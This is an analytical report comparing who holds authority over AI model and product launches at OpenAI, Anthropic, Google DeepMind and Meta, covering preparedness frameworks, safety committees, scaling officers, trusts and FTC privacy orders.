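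That summer, OpenAI also lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). New leaders can be as strict as their predecessors, but a chief executive may listen to them less because they have had less time to earn trust.

One case from February 2026 looks more like the disputes at the platforms. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to release erotica in ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported. The company said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. If OpenAI fired her for her objection, the case is strong evidence that staff could not safely oppose a launch, but it is no evidence of that if the company's explanation is true.

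### Where the work went

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike, thanking him and promising to raise the company's safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models in development and less reliance on theory about future ones. For launches, this is a serious answer, since testing the next model can change the decision to release it, and research on superintelligence usually can't. But it doesn't answer Leike's complaint about priorities, because a company can test its next model and also fund research on later ones.

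OpenAI's other reply was that the work continued elsewhere in the company. Google and Meta had also dispersed safety and responsibility teams, and all three companies argued that safety should be part of work throughout the organization, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a part in leaders' decisions. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, which defends the dispersal of safety work, argues that a separate team can encourage an "us vs. them" attitude between safety staff and others. It concedes that this applies less neatly to Superalignment, which did core research.

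OpenAI's account has some independent support. Kokotajlo, a critic, said some members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI gave the same explanation in February 2026 when it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people. A spokesperson called it a routine reorganization and said the members were doing similar work in their new posts, but could not say exactly where those posts were (TechCrunch, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Meta said much the same about its responsible innovation team in 2022.

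Dispersing safety work makes it harder for anyone to check that a promise is being kept. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so scattered that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it.

Kolter gave the fullest version of OpenAI's reply when he testified in the Musk trial. He said about 200 people at the company worked on safety, in groups that covered safeguards and testing, preparedness, alignment, the rules for how models should behave, and investigations. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that he also said other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done. As chair of the committee that oversees safety, he was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in defending the arrangements he oversaw. Even if other teams were doing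 some of the research, much of it could have been cut. Headcount is also a poor guide to authority, since Facebook's executives had the final say even though its civic integrity team was larger than OpenAI's safety groups combined.

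## The view that labs gave safety more power: OpenAI's chain of approval

The opposite view starts with the labs' written commitments. When Zuckerberg let the surgery filters back onto Instagram, no known Meta rule required him to get anyone's approval. OpenAI has published rules on which tests a powerful model must go through before release, who reviews the results, who decides and who can reverse the decision. It has also signed an agreement with California's attorney general about a board committee's power to halt a release. No trust-and-safety team at the large platforms seems to have had anything similar.

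People can hold this view without believing that OpenAI's executives are more cautious than Meta's. A written threshold puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch, because a model above the threshold needs safeguards before launch. If a committee can reverse a launch decision, a chief executive who overrides a safety objection may have to defend the override to that committee.

OpenAI is the strongest example for the view that labs gave safety more power, but it supports that view much more clearly for its directors than for its safety staff. The staff still advise, and the power to stop a launch belongs to a few board members, who acquired it in stages.

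### The board shared with Microsoft and the first framework

The earliest of these bodies was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time. Microsoft says the two companies began the process in 2021. They agreed that the board would review models above certain capability thresholds before their first release, and GPT-4 was one of the models it reviewed.

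On the scale of powers, this was at least a mandatory review. It may have been a veto, but Microsoft's description doesn't cover what happened if the members disagreed. A joint board is partly outside each company, which should make it harder for one chief executive to overrule. But Microsoft wanted to sell products built on OpenAI's models, so its members had less reason to refuse a launch than a regulator would have.

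OpenAI set out its own process in December 2023, a month after the board fired Altman and he returned. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of people from across the company. A separate Preparedness team tested the models and sent monthly reports to SAG, the company's leaders and the board. SAG's chair sent each case to the leaders with suggested next steps, and copied in the board. The chief executive, or someone he chose, was the "default decision-maker on all decisions", and the board could reverse those decisions. The joint board with Microsoft had no role in this process.

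The document also set a firm rule. OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The document illustrated the process with two hypothetical cases, one involving a dangerously persuasive model and the other a model nearing the critical level in cybersecurity. In both, the leaders agreed with SAG and the board let the decision stand. A case in which they disagreed would have been more informative, because that is when it matters who has the final say.

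### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 the board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and put Altman on it, along with three other directors: Bret Taylor (the board's chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The other five members were employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine original members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company whose launches they were to assess. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), so on the scale it was only a body that the board consulted.

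OpenAI rebuilt the committee that September, after its first 90-day review. Zico Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June, as the other members. Altman and the five employees left the committee, which made it more independent but removed the members who knew the models best. The remaining directors therefore had to rely on briefings from company leaders and regular contact with the safety teams.

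According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee also gained the power to oversee launches "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. It had already reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

A delay that lasts until the committee's concerns are resolved has no fixed end, so it is closer to a veto than to the two-week delay in the stranger-matching example, which the product head could wait out. The phrase "along with the full board" left some doubt about whether the committee's four directors could delay a launch by themselves. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the authority to delay as the committee's own. If that is right, the committee's power was at the fifth level of the scale, a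 veto that only the board can override.

### One model's path to release

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework contains the most detailed public account of how OpenAI decides on a launch. Suppose the company has trained a model that might give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI calls this the "High" capability threshold in biology. The model would go through these steps:

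1. Staff check whether the framework applies. It covers any launch that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an earlier safeguards report does not address. SAG makes the final decision in unclear cases.
2. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. In biology, the tests cover every stage from the idea for a weapon to its release. The results go to SAG in a Capabilities Report.
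3. SAG judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the evidence is too thin, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
4. For a model above the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains.
5. SAG recommends the launch, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
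6. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision. He can accept the remaining risk.
7. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

SAG makes a few decisions, mainly about what the framework covers and which threats to plan for, but it only advises on launches. The leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. OpenAI adds that leaders can decide without SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch by answering late or not at all. This puts SAG slightly below a full mandatory review on the scale, although it ordinarily reviews every covered launch.

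The framework's central rule is stricter than this suggests, because it requires a model at the High level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. But nobody has set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The chief executive decides after SAG gives its assessment, so he could approve a launch against SAG's advice without breaking the rule if he judged the safeguards good enough. SAG has also committed to keeping its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which probably makes it less likely to recommend a delay.

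SAG's real authority may still be large. A chief executive who cannot judge a laboratory study is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, and will usually do what the experts suggest. An override would also leave a record, because OpenAI documents SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. By contrast, the Meta employee who disagreed with Zuckerberg about the filters could record her objection only by emailing him. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but not whether SAG agreed.

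How SAG's cases reach the board has become less clear since 2023. Under the first framework, SAG sent each case to the board and the leaders at the same time, and the board received the relevant documents without having to ask. The 2025 version gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and the right to demand information. That could work equally well, but directors need to know about an issue before they can demand a report on it.

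A bigger gap is in the risks the framework covers. In 2025 it tracked three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list that April and handled it through other policies. The platforms' safety staff had worried most about harms such as damage to teenagers' mental health. A chatbot that caused such damage would not reach any of the framework's thresholds, so the seven steps would not require anyone to stop its launch.

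### The agreement with California

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit that had always controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It appoints and can remove the company's directors. The change gave California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, some bargaining power because attorneys general supervise charities and their assets. He agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Four of its 28 clauses matter most for launches.

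Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on matters of safety and security, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". In the stranger-matching example, these directors should count the losses of users and families, and wait for the age check.

The duty is hard to enforce. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that a fast launch serves it, by spreading the benefits sooner or by keeping OpenAI ahead of a more careless rival. Clause 8 also applies only if someone first classifies the question as one of safety, so it does not cover a launch that the company treats as an ordinary business matter.

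Under clause 9, the SSC stays with the nonprofit. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That right has to be consistent with practice before the restructuring, a standard that is hard for outsiders to apply because they do not know what the practice was.

The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the company's board (clause 10). But Kolter, the chair, can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on AI safety and security. This lets him hear the commercial case for a launch without voting on the company's business. The clause applies only to the chair, so the other members can serve on both boards.

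Clause 11 is the strongest of the four. It confirms that the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the risk thresholds would permit the launch. The committee therefore does not have to prove that a model has crossed a threshold, and it can act on harms that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. Without this clause, an executive could argue that any model below every threshold can be released. Kolter takes a broad view of the committee's job. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effect of AI models on people's mental health.

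Clauses 9 and 11 seem to imply different defaults. Under an approval right, a launch waits for the committee's answer, while under a power to halt, it goes ahead unless the members step in. The word "effective" suggests that the committee need not sign off on every release. Four part-time directors could hardly review every product change anyway, but whether a major model has to wait for their approval matters a great deal.

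Either way, the committee belongs on the fifth level of the scale. The chief executive has no stated power to override it, though the nonprofit's board could presumably change the committee's members or powers. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but does not need his consent.

The agreement does not raise the committee to the sixth level, because the California Attorney General cannot refuse a launch under it. It gives him information and a way to enforce its terms. Members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. If OpenAI's leaders ignored a decision by the committee to halt a release, California could take them to court. That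 makes an override riskier, as damages and fines did in the stranger-matching example.

Kolter told O'Brien that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They may therefore have changed little about how OpenAI reviewed its next model. Their main effect was to make those powers harder for OpenAI to take back, which it could previously have done without telling any regulator.

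### Delaware's conditions and a new director

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so it also needed that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, not to object. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI is all of humanity. She opened her review in October 2024, when OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan after she and Bonta pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

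Her conditions largely match California's, including the power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit. She also required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, counting the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. This protects the committee indirectly, because if every director sat on both boards, the same people would be asking the company to grow and deciding when to hold it back.

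In September 2026, about a month before that year was up, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to align advanced AI with human interests, and evaluated frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer there. He and Kolter are two directors who serve only the nonprofit.

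Christiano's appointment to the committee partly addresses Rosie Campbell's worry that the directors who took over after Altman's return lacked safety experience. A member who has spent years testing models can question a Capabilities Report instead of taking it on trust. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this moves real authority toward the people who hold formal authority. But he has one vote on the committee, and his appointment did not add to its powers.

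### The missing contract and the old framework

The contract required by clause 9 is the best place to look for what counts as an action "relating to safety and security". OpenAI had to send it and any material amendments to the attorney general but did not have to publish it, and more than a year later does not appear to have published it. The lack of public terms matters most for products like the erotica in ChatGPT that a safety executive opposed before OpenAI fired her. Such a product changes what an existing model may do for its users, and the company might regard it as a business decision. If the contract supports that reading, the committee's approval right would not cover the product.

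Clause 9 of the public text quotes the nonprofit board's decision of September 2024, which gave the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment". Clause 11 covers AI systems as well as models and doesn't mention the contract, so the power to halt a release probably extends further than the approval right. The attorney general can also compare what OpenAI does with what it signed, but an employee who thinks a launch should have gone to the committee can't do so unless someone shows them the contract.

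OpenAI's April 2025 framework also does not reflect its agreement with California. Appendix B gives the chief executive "all final decisions". The committee can review those decisions, but only the board can reverse them. The appendix contains nothing about halting a model that is below the thresholds. OpenAI wrote it six months before the agreement, so the original omission is understandable.

OpenAI has since had chances to fix it. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, published seven months after the deal, referred readers to Appendix B for details of how the company decides on deployments. The framework gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for European purposes, but mentions the SSC only as a body that will see material changes to the rules. In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, but it had apparently not published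 it by September 1, when its announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 version.

The mismatch probably has little legal effect, since a company policy can hardly cancel a power that the nonprofit's board granted and OpenAI confirmed to two states. It could matter more inside the company, where people tend to follow the written procedure. A product lead who followed Appendix B exactly would get the chief executive's approval and consider the launch settled. The committee might not have seen the model by then, depending on practices that Appendix B does not describe.

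An open letter from October 2026 is another sign that the published chain is incomplete. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the bodies they considered responsible for overseeing safety: the SSC, SAG and a Mission Advisory Council. Appendix B doesn't mention a Mission Advisory Council. The three also asked for well-defined internal procedures, which suggests that even people who worked on safety at OpenAI found the existing ones unclear.

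Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments to the two states could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or could have no effect in practice. He wanted to see whether Kolter's committee could hire staff. Kolter declined to say then whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Two formal delays have since become public.

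## Scaling officers and release committees at Anthropic and other labs

At OpenAI, safety staff make recommendations and the chief executive decides. Anthropic requires a second approval, from its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. This officer has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which gives some support to the view that the labs increased the authority of safety staff. Anthropic's outside trustees, however, have less direct power over a launch than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

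### What the officer can decide

According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*, Sam McCandlish was Anthropic's first scaling officer, and Jared Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024, when the company issued the second version of its framework. Both men are co-founders and were already executives when they took the role. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 8, 2026, calls the officer "a designated member of staff" and gives no name.

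The officer can make several decisions alone, including how to interpret the policy. This power is significant because the capability thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research is plausibly doubling the pace of AI progress. It has rewritten that definition twice this year. In July it decided that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI.

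The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and checks whether the work gets enough resources. Leike's team at OpenAI had no such executive to appeal to when the company refused it computing power. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the company's trust can each trigger an outside review of a report on a highly capable model by judging that the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to assess its conclusions. The reviewers publish their comments but cannot stop a launch.

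A launch also needs the chief executive's approval. Under the policy, the chief executive and the scaling officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. Read literally, this lets either one refuse. But the policy has no rules for resolving a disagreement between them or for appointing and dismissing the officer. A chief executive who can replace the officer can get around the officer's refusal, although this would be conspicuous.

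### From risk assessment to decision

Anthropic's main safety document is the Risk Report, an assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models that it publishes every three to six months. The policy sets out this procedure:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
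3. The chief executive and the officer receive the report together with the comments, and make the final decision.
4. They send the decision, the report and the employees' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.
5. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Such an argument holds that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models pose much of the same danger anyway.

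The fourth step gives employees a route to the directors that OpenAI's 2025 framework lacks. A specialist who thinks a test was too weak can say so in writing, and the directors receive the comment without having to ask for it, though only after the two executives have decided.

The fifth step is a real veto, and it applies where a company under competitive pressure is most likely to rationalize a launch, but its trigger is weak. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 version, describes the rule as applying when a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. The text now in force requires the marginal-risk argument to play "a major role", and nobody is assigned to judge whether it does. The chief executive and the officer will presumably judge that themselves, and they can keep the decision by resting their case on other grounds.

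Another problem is that Risk Reports do not accompany each release, and they cover models that the public may have been using for months. When Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, and the officer's duties include approving deployment decisions. However, the steps that involve the board and the trust apply to the Risk Reports. The trustees get regular briefings on training and test results, so they should know that a major model is coming, but customers can get it before the trustees have seen a full assessment.

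Like OpenAI's framework, the policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

### Claude Opus 4 and later models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under an earlier version of its scaling policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since October 2024 its staff had also needed to make an affirmative case that a new model was far enough below each capability threshold, not just that no test had shown it to be above one. Anthropic has since made its commitment not to train or deploy such models without safeguards less absolute.

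Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold either, but it launched the model with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. These included classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous material) and tighter security around the model's weights. Unlike Zuckerberg's decision on the surgery filters, Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch, and this changed what the company released.

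About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign government. It argued that ordinary users were more likely to get weapons advice by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. The argument is reasonable, but a rule restrains a company less if the company can change it just before a model has to meet it. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

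Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has since become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so as not to rely on that judgment alone. The greater role of judgment gives more authority in practice to the specialists who draft the assessment and the two executives who sign it.

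The automated-research threshold came up again that autumn. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that the company's report on its newest model, dated a day earlier, put that model below the threshold. Zinner adds that both statements could be true, because one was about a single model and the other about where the research was heading.

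Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to hold back a launch, but it triggers the rule on outside review and calls for measures such as logging and analyzing all critical AI development work. The policy recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, a strong argument that the models will not enable or cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. The company commits to delay only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. When Amodei put off training the next model by at least six weeks, he said no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The policy lets the company delay training at any time, so this delay is better evidence about Amodei's judgment than about how binding the rules are.

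### Reporting a breach

Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they prefer, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board quarterly on all reports, including those it finds unsubstantiated. A substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk goes to the board promptly. In early 2026 Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

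This process covers breaches of the policy, but an executive can approve a risky launch without breaching it. An employee who accepts that everyone followed the procedure but still thinks the decision was wrong has to rely on the comments that accompany the Risk Report, so it matters how many people see the full report. Until July, the unredacted version went to all staff with regular clearance. Since then, Anthropic has had to show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with a few redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

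About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether the decisions were sound.

The lapses Anthropic has admitted were small. In the policy's first year, one round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk to its models' safety. It then responded in part by relaxing the deadline it had missed, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic may have been right that rushing makes tests worse. It also replaced the numerical margin with a more general requirement.

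### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep Anthropic from being run only for its investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and whose main power is to choose and remove directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, confirms that the directors chosen by the trust make up a majority of the board's authorized seats.

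The trustees can choose directors, but they cannot halt a release themselves, as OpenAI's committee can. Trustees who objected to a release would first have to persuade the directors they had appointed. If that failed, they would have to remove some of them, find replacements, and wait for the new majority to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That could easily take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day.

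The threat of removal may still influence the directors, and through them the chief executive, long before anyone carries it out. Its strength depends on details such as vacancies. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the online forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats in October 2026, and one of the four reserved for directors chosen by the trust was empty. The chief executive, Amodei, could break ties, so if the trust's three directors had opposed a launch that he and the other two directors supported, he would have had the deciding vote.

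Anthropic listed its shares in November. Under the structure in the filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust agreement is not public, as loops noted, so outsiders cannot check everything that might limit or end the trustees' power.

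Anthropic's directors also have a different legal duty from OpenAI's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, whereas OpenAI's directors must leave stockholders' interests out of safety decisions. In the stranger-matching example, a director at Anthropic could weigh both the company's loss from waiting and the harm to families.

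The trust has acquired some powers that bear more directly on launches. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. It can also veto reports that depend on marginal risk. That veto comes from a company policy, and the board must consult the trustees before changing the policy but doesn't need their consent. The trustees could defend the veto by replacing a majority of the board, but this would be slow.

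### A check or a coordinator

Most of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties are coordination, such as proposing changes to the policy, finding resources for it and reading contracts. A senior executive does these better than an outsider because other departments will cooperate. The officer is also likely to be an effective check on teams lower down in the company, since a product team that wanted to skip a test would probably find an officer who is also a co-founder harder to defy than a safety specialist.

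The officer's ability to check the chief executive is more doubtful. A second approval helps only if the second person notices different things or gives weight to different losses. If each would wrongly approve one unsafe model in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one in 25. If they made the same mistakes, the second approval would prevent none of them. At Anthropic, the officer and chief executive read the same report by the same specialists. McCandlish and Kaplan, as co-founders, also share voting control with Amodei, as described in the filing, and presumably share his hope that the company will succeed.

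Being a founder does help, because a founder with wealth and votes is much harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, who can lose a job for refusing a launch. Personal standing matters a lot, as Sutskever's team at OpenAI found after he lost his. A founder who is a scientist may also understand the evidence better than the chief executive, which would give the officer much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

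The officer is therefore best described as a coordinator with a veto, who knows enough to use it well but has little institutional reason to use it against the chief executive. Anthropic does not appear to have published any case of the officer refusing a launch that the chief executive wanted, which would be good evidence of a stronger role. The officer would be more of a check if they answered to the trust, served a fixed term and held no shares, but they would also lose some of the standing that makes product teams listen.

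### Google DeepMind's launch forum

At Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). Products built on the models go through separate reviews, some by central risk experts and some by forums for particular kinds of application. These reviews cover new uses of an existing model, which may fall outside OpenAI's rules.

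The AGI Futures Council sits above these forums and is made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Google describes the council as complementing the launch forums, which does not establish that it can reverse their decisions. Its members could no doubt stop a launch, given their positions, but they are also responsible for Google's profits.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the lab's rules on severe risks. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* restates those rules as questions and answers. It describes a process in which the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough to release. The model becomes generally available only if that body approves. This is a stricter default than a power to halt, because a general release can't go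 ahead if the body makes no decision.

The wording lets Google choose which body is "appropriate", so the strength of the rule depends on who sits on that body and whom they report to. At Google they are all insiders, which limits how independent their approval can be. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the April 2026 update an improvement overall but called its new governance section "thin", with little accountability to anyone outside the company.

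### Who decides at each lab

Anthropic has two rows in the table because its rules change when the case for going ahead depends on marginal risk.

| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | Does the decider answer for revenue? | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone he designates | The board can reverse the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Yes | Company policy for the chief executive's decision; an agreement enforceable in court for the committee's power |
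| Anthropic, usual case | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No stated override; the board can replace the chief executive | The chief executive does; both known officers were also executives | Voluntary company policy |
| Anthropic, marginal-risk case | Internal specialists, then the two executives | The board and the trust must both approve | No stated override; the board can change the rule after consulting the trust | Directors must weigh stockholders' interests; trustees have no financial stake | Voluntary company policy; the trust's power over directors comes from its special shares |
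| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Launch Review forum | Unclear | Unclear for the forum; members of the AGI Futures Council do | Company policy |

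## The view that safety review belongs inside product work: Meta

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all make their formal safety decision late in development, when the model exists and people are waiting to release it. The case for moving review inside product work starts from this timing, because a reviewer at that stage can ask for a delay or a small fix, but seldom for a different design. A separate team that must approve everything also holds up harmless changes while it looks for the few dangerous ones. Its approval may even make the product team more careless, since someone else has taken responsibility for the risk.

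Some of this view fits what happened at the platforms. For example, Meta's responsible innovation team advised Facebook Dating at the design stage against a race filter. A product team may also confide more in an adviser than in someone with a veto, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests.

People who hold this view tend to recommend both embedding, where a safety specialist works alongside the engineers from the start, and automation, where software sorts the routine cases and attaches standard requirements to them. The two can conflict, because embedding gives a product team more expert help and automation usually gives it less. Meta is a useful example because US regulators made it review every product change for privacy, and in 2025 it began to automate most of its reviews.

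### What Facebook must review before a launch

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, charged that Facebook had let outside developers see information that users thought they had restricted. Facebook settled. The FTC (2012) explained that it could not fine the company because the law behind the charges carried no civil penalties, but that a breach of the settlement order would carry them. The order required outside audits every two years for 20 years and a privacy program for "new and existing products" (quoted in U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020).

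Seven years later the US government sued Facebook for breaking that order. It alleged, among other things, that the company had misled users about their control over their data and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which the FTC issued in April 2020, although two commissioners dissented.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook to carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that collects, uses or shares personal information, even if the change is small. The review covers the risks, the safeguards against them, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. Facebook must then record which safeguards it is adding and whether the review ended in approval, approval with conditions or rejection.

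Changes that pose a material privacy risk also need a written report, called a Privacy Review Statement. These changes include completely new products, products aimed at minors, and anything that uses health, financial or biometric data. The report must list the known safeguards the company rejected and explain why. In the stranger-matching example, a product head who launched without the age check might have had to explain that decision in writing, and the FTC could have asked to read it.

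That would apply only if the company treated the danger to children as a privacy risk. The order also covers the "integrity" of information, meaning its protection from unauthorized destruction, corruption or falsification. Meta's integrity staff deal instead with violent content and false claims, so the order gave their proposals no legal backing. It also didn't require anyone to consider whether cosmetic-surgery filters harmed young women.

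### The officers, the committee and the assessor

Designated compliance officers run the privacy program, and one of them must be the chief privacy officer for product. Every quarter they send the chief executive and the outside assessor a report with all of that quarter's privacy decisions attached. The board's privacy committee approves their appointment, and Facebook can remove them from the role only if a majority of the committee agrees. Anthropic's published policy does not give its Responsible Scaling Officer similar protection against removal.

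The committee is made up of independent directors, none of whom can be Facebook executives or employees. It meets at least quarterly, and at each quarterly meeting it talks to the assessor without managers in the room. Removing a director for good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, so a founder with a bare majority could not do it alone.

The assessor is an outside professional who examines the whole program every two years. Facebook picks the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must both approve. The assessor must not base findings mainly on managers' assurances. Facebook chose the firm Protiviti, with the government's approval, according to the FTC's May 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*.

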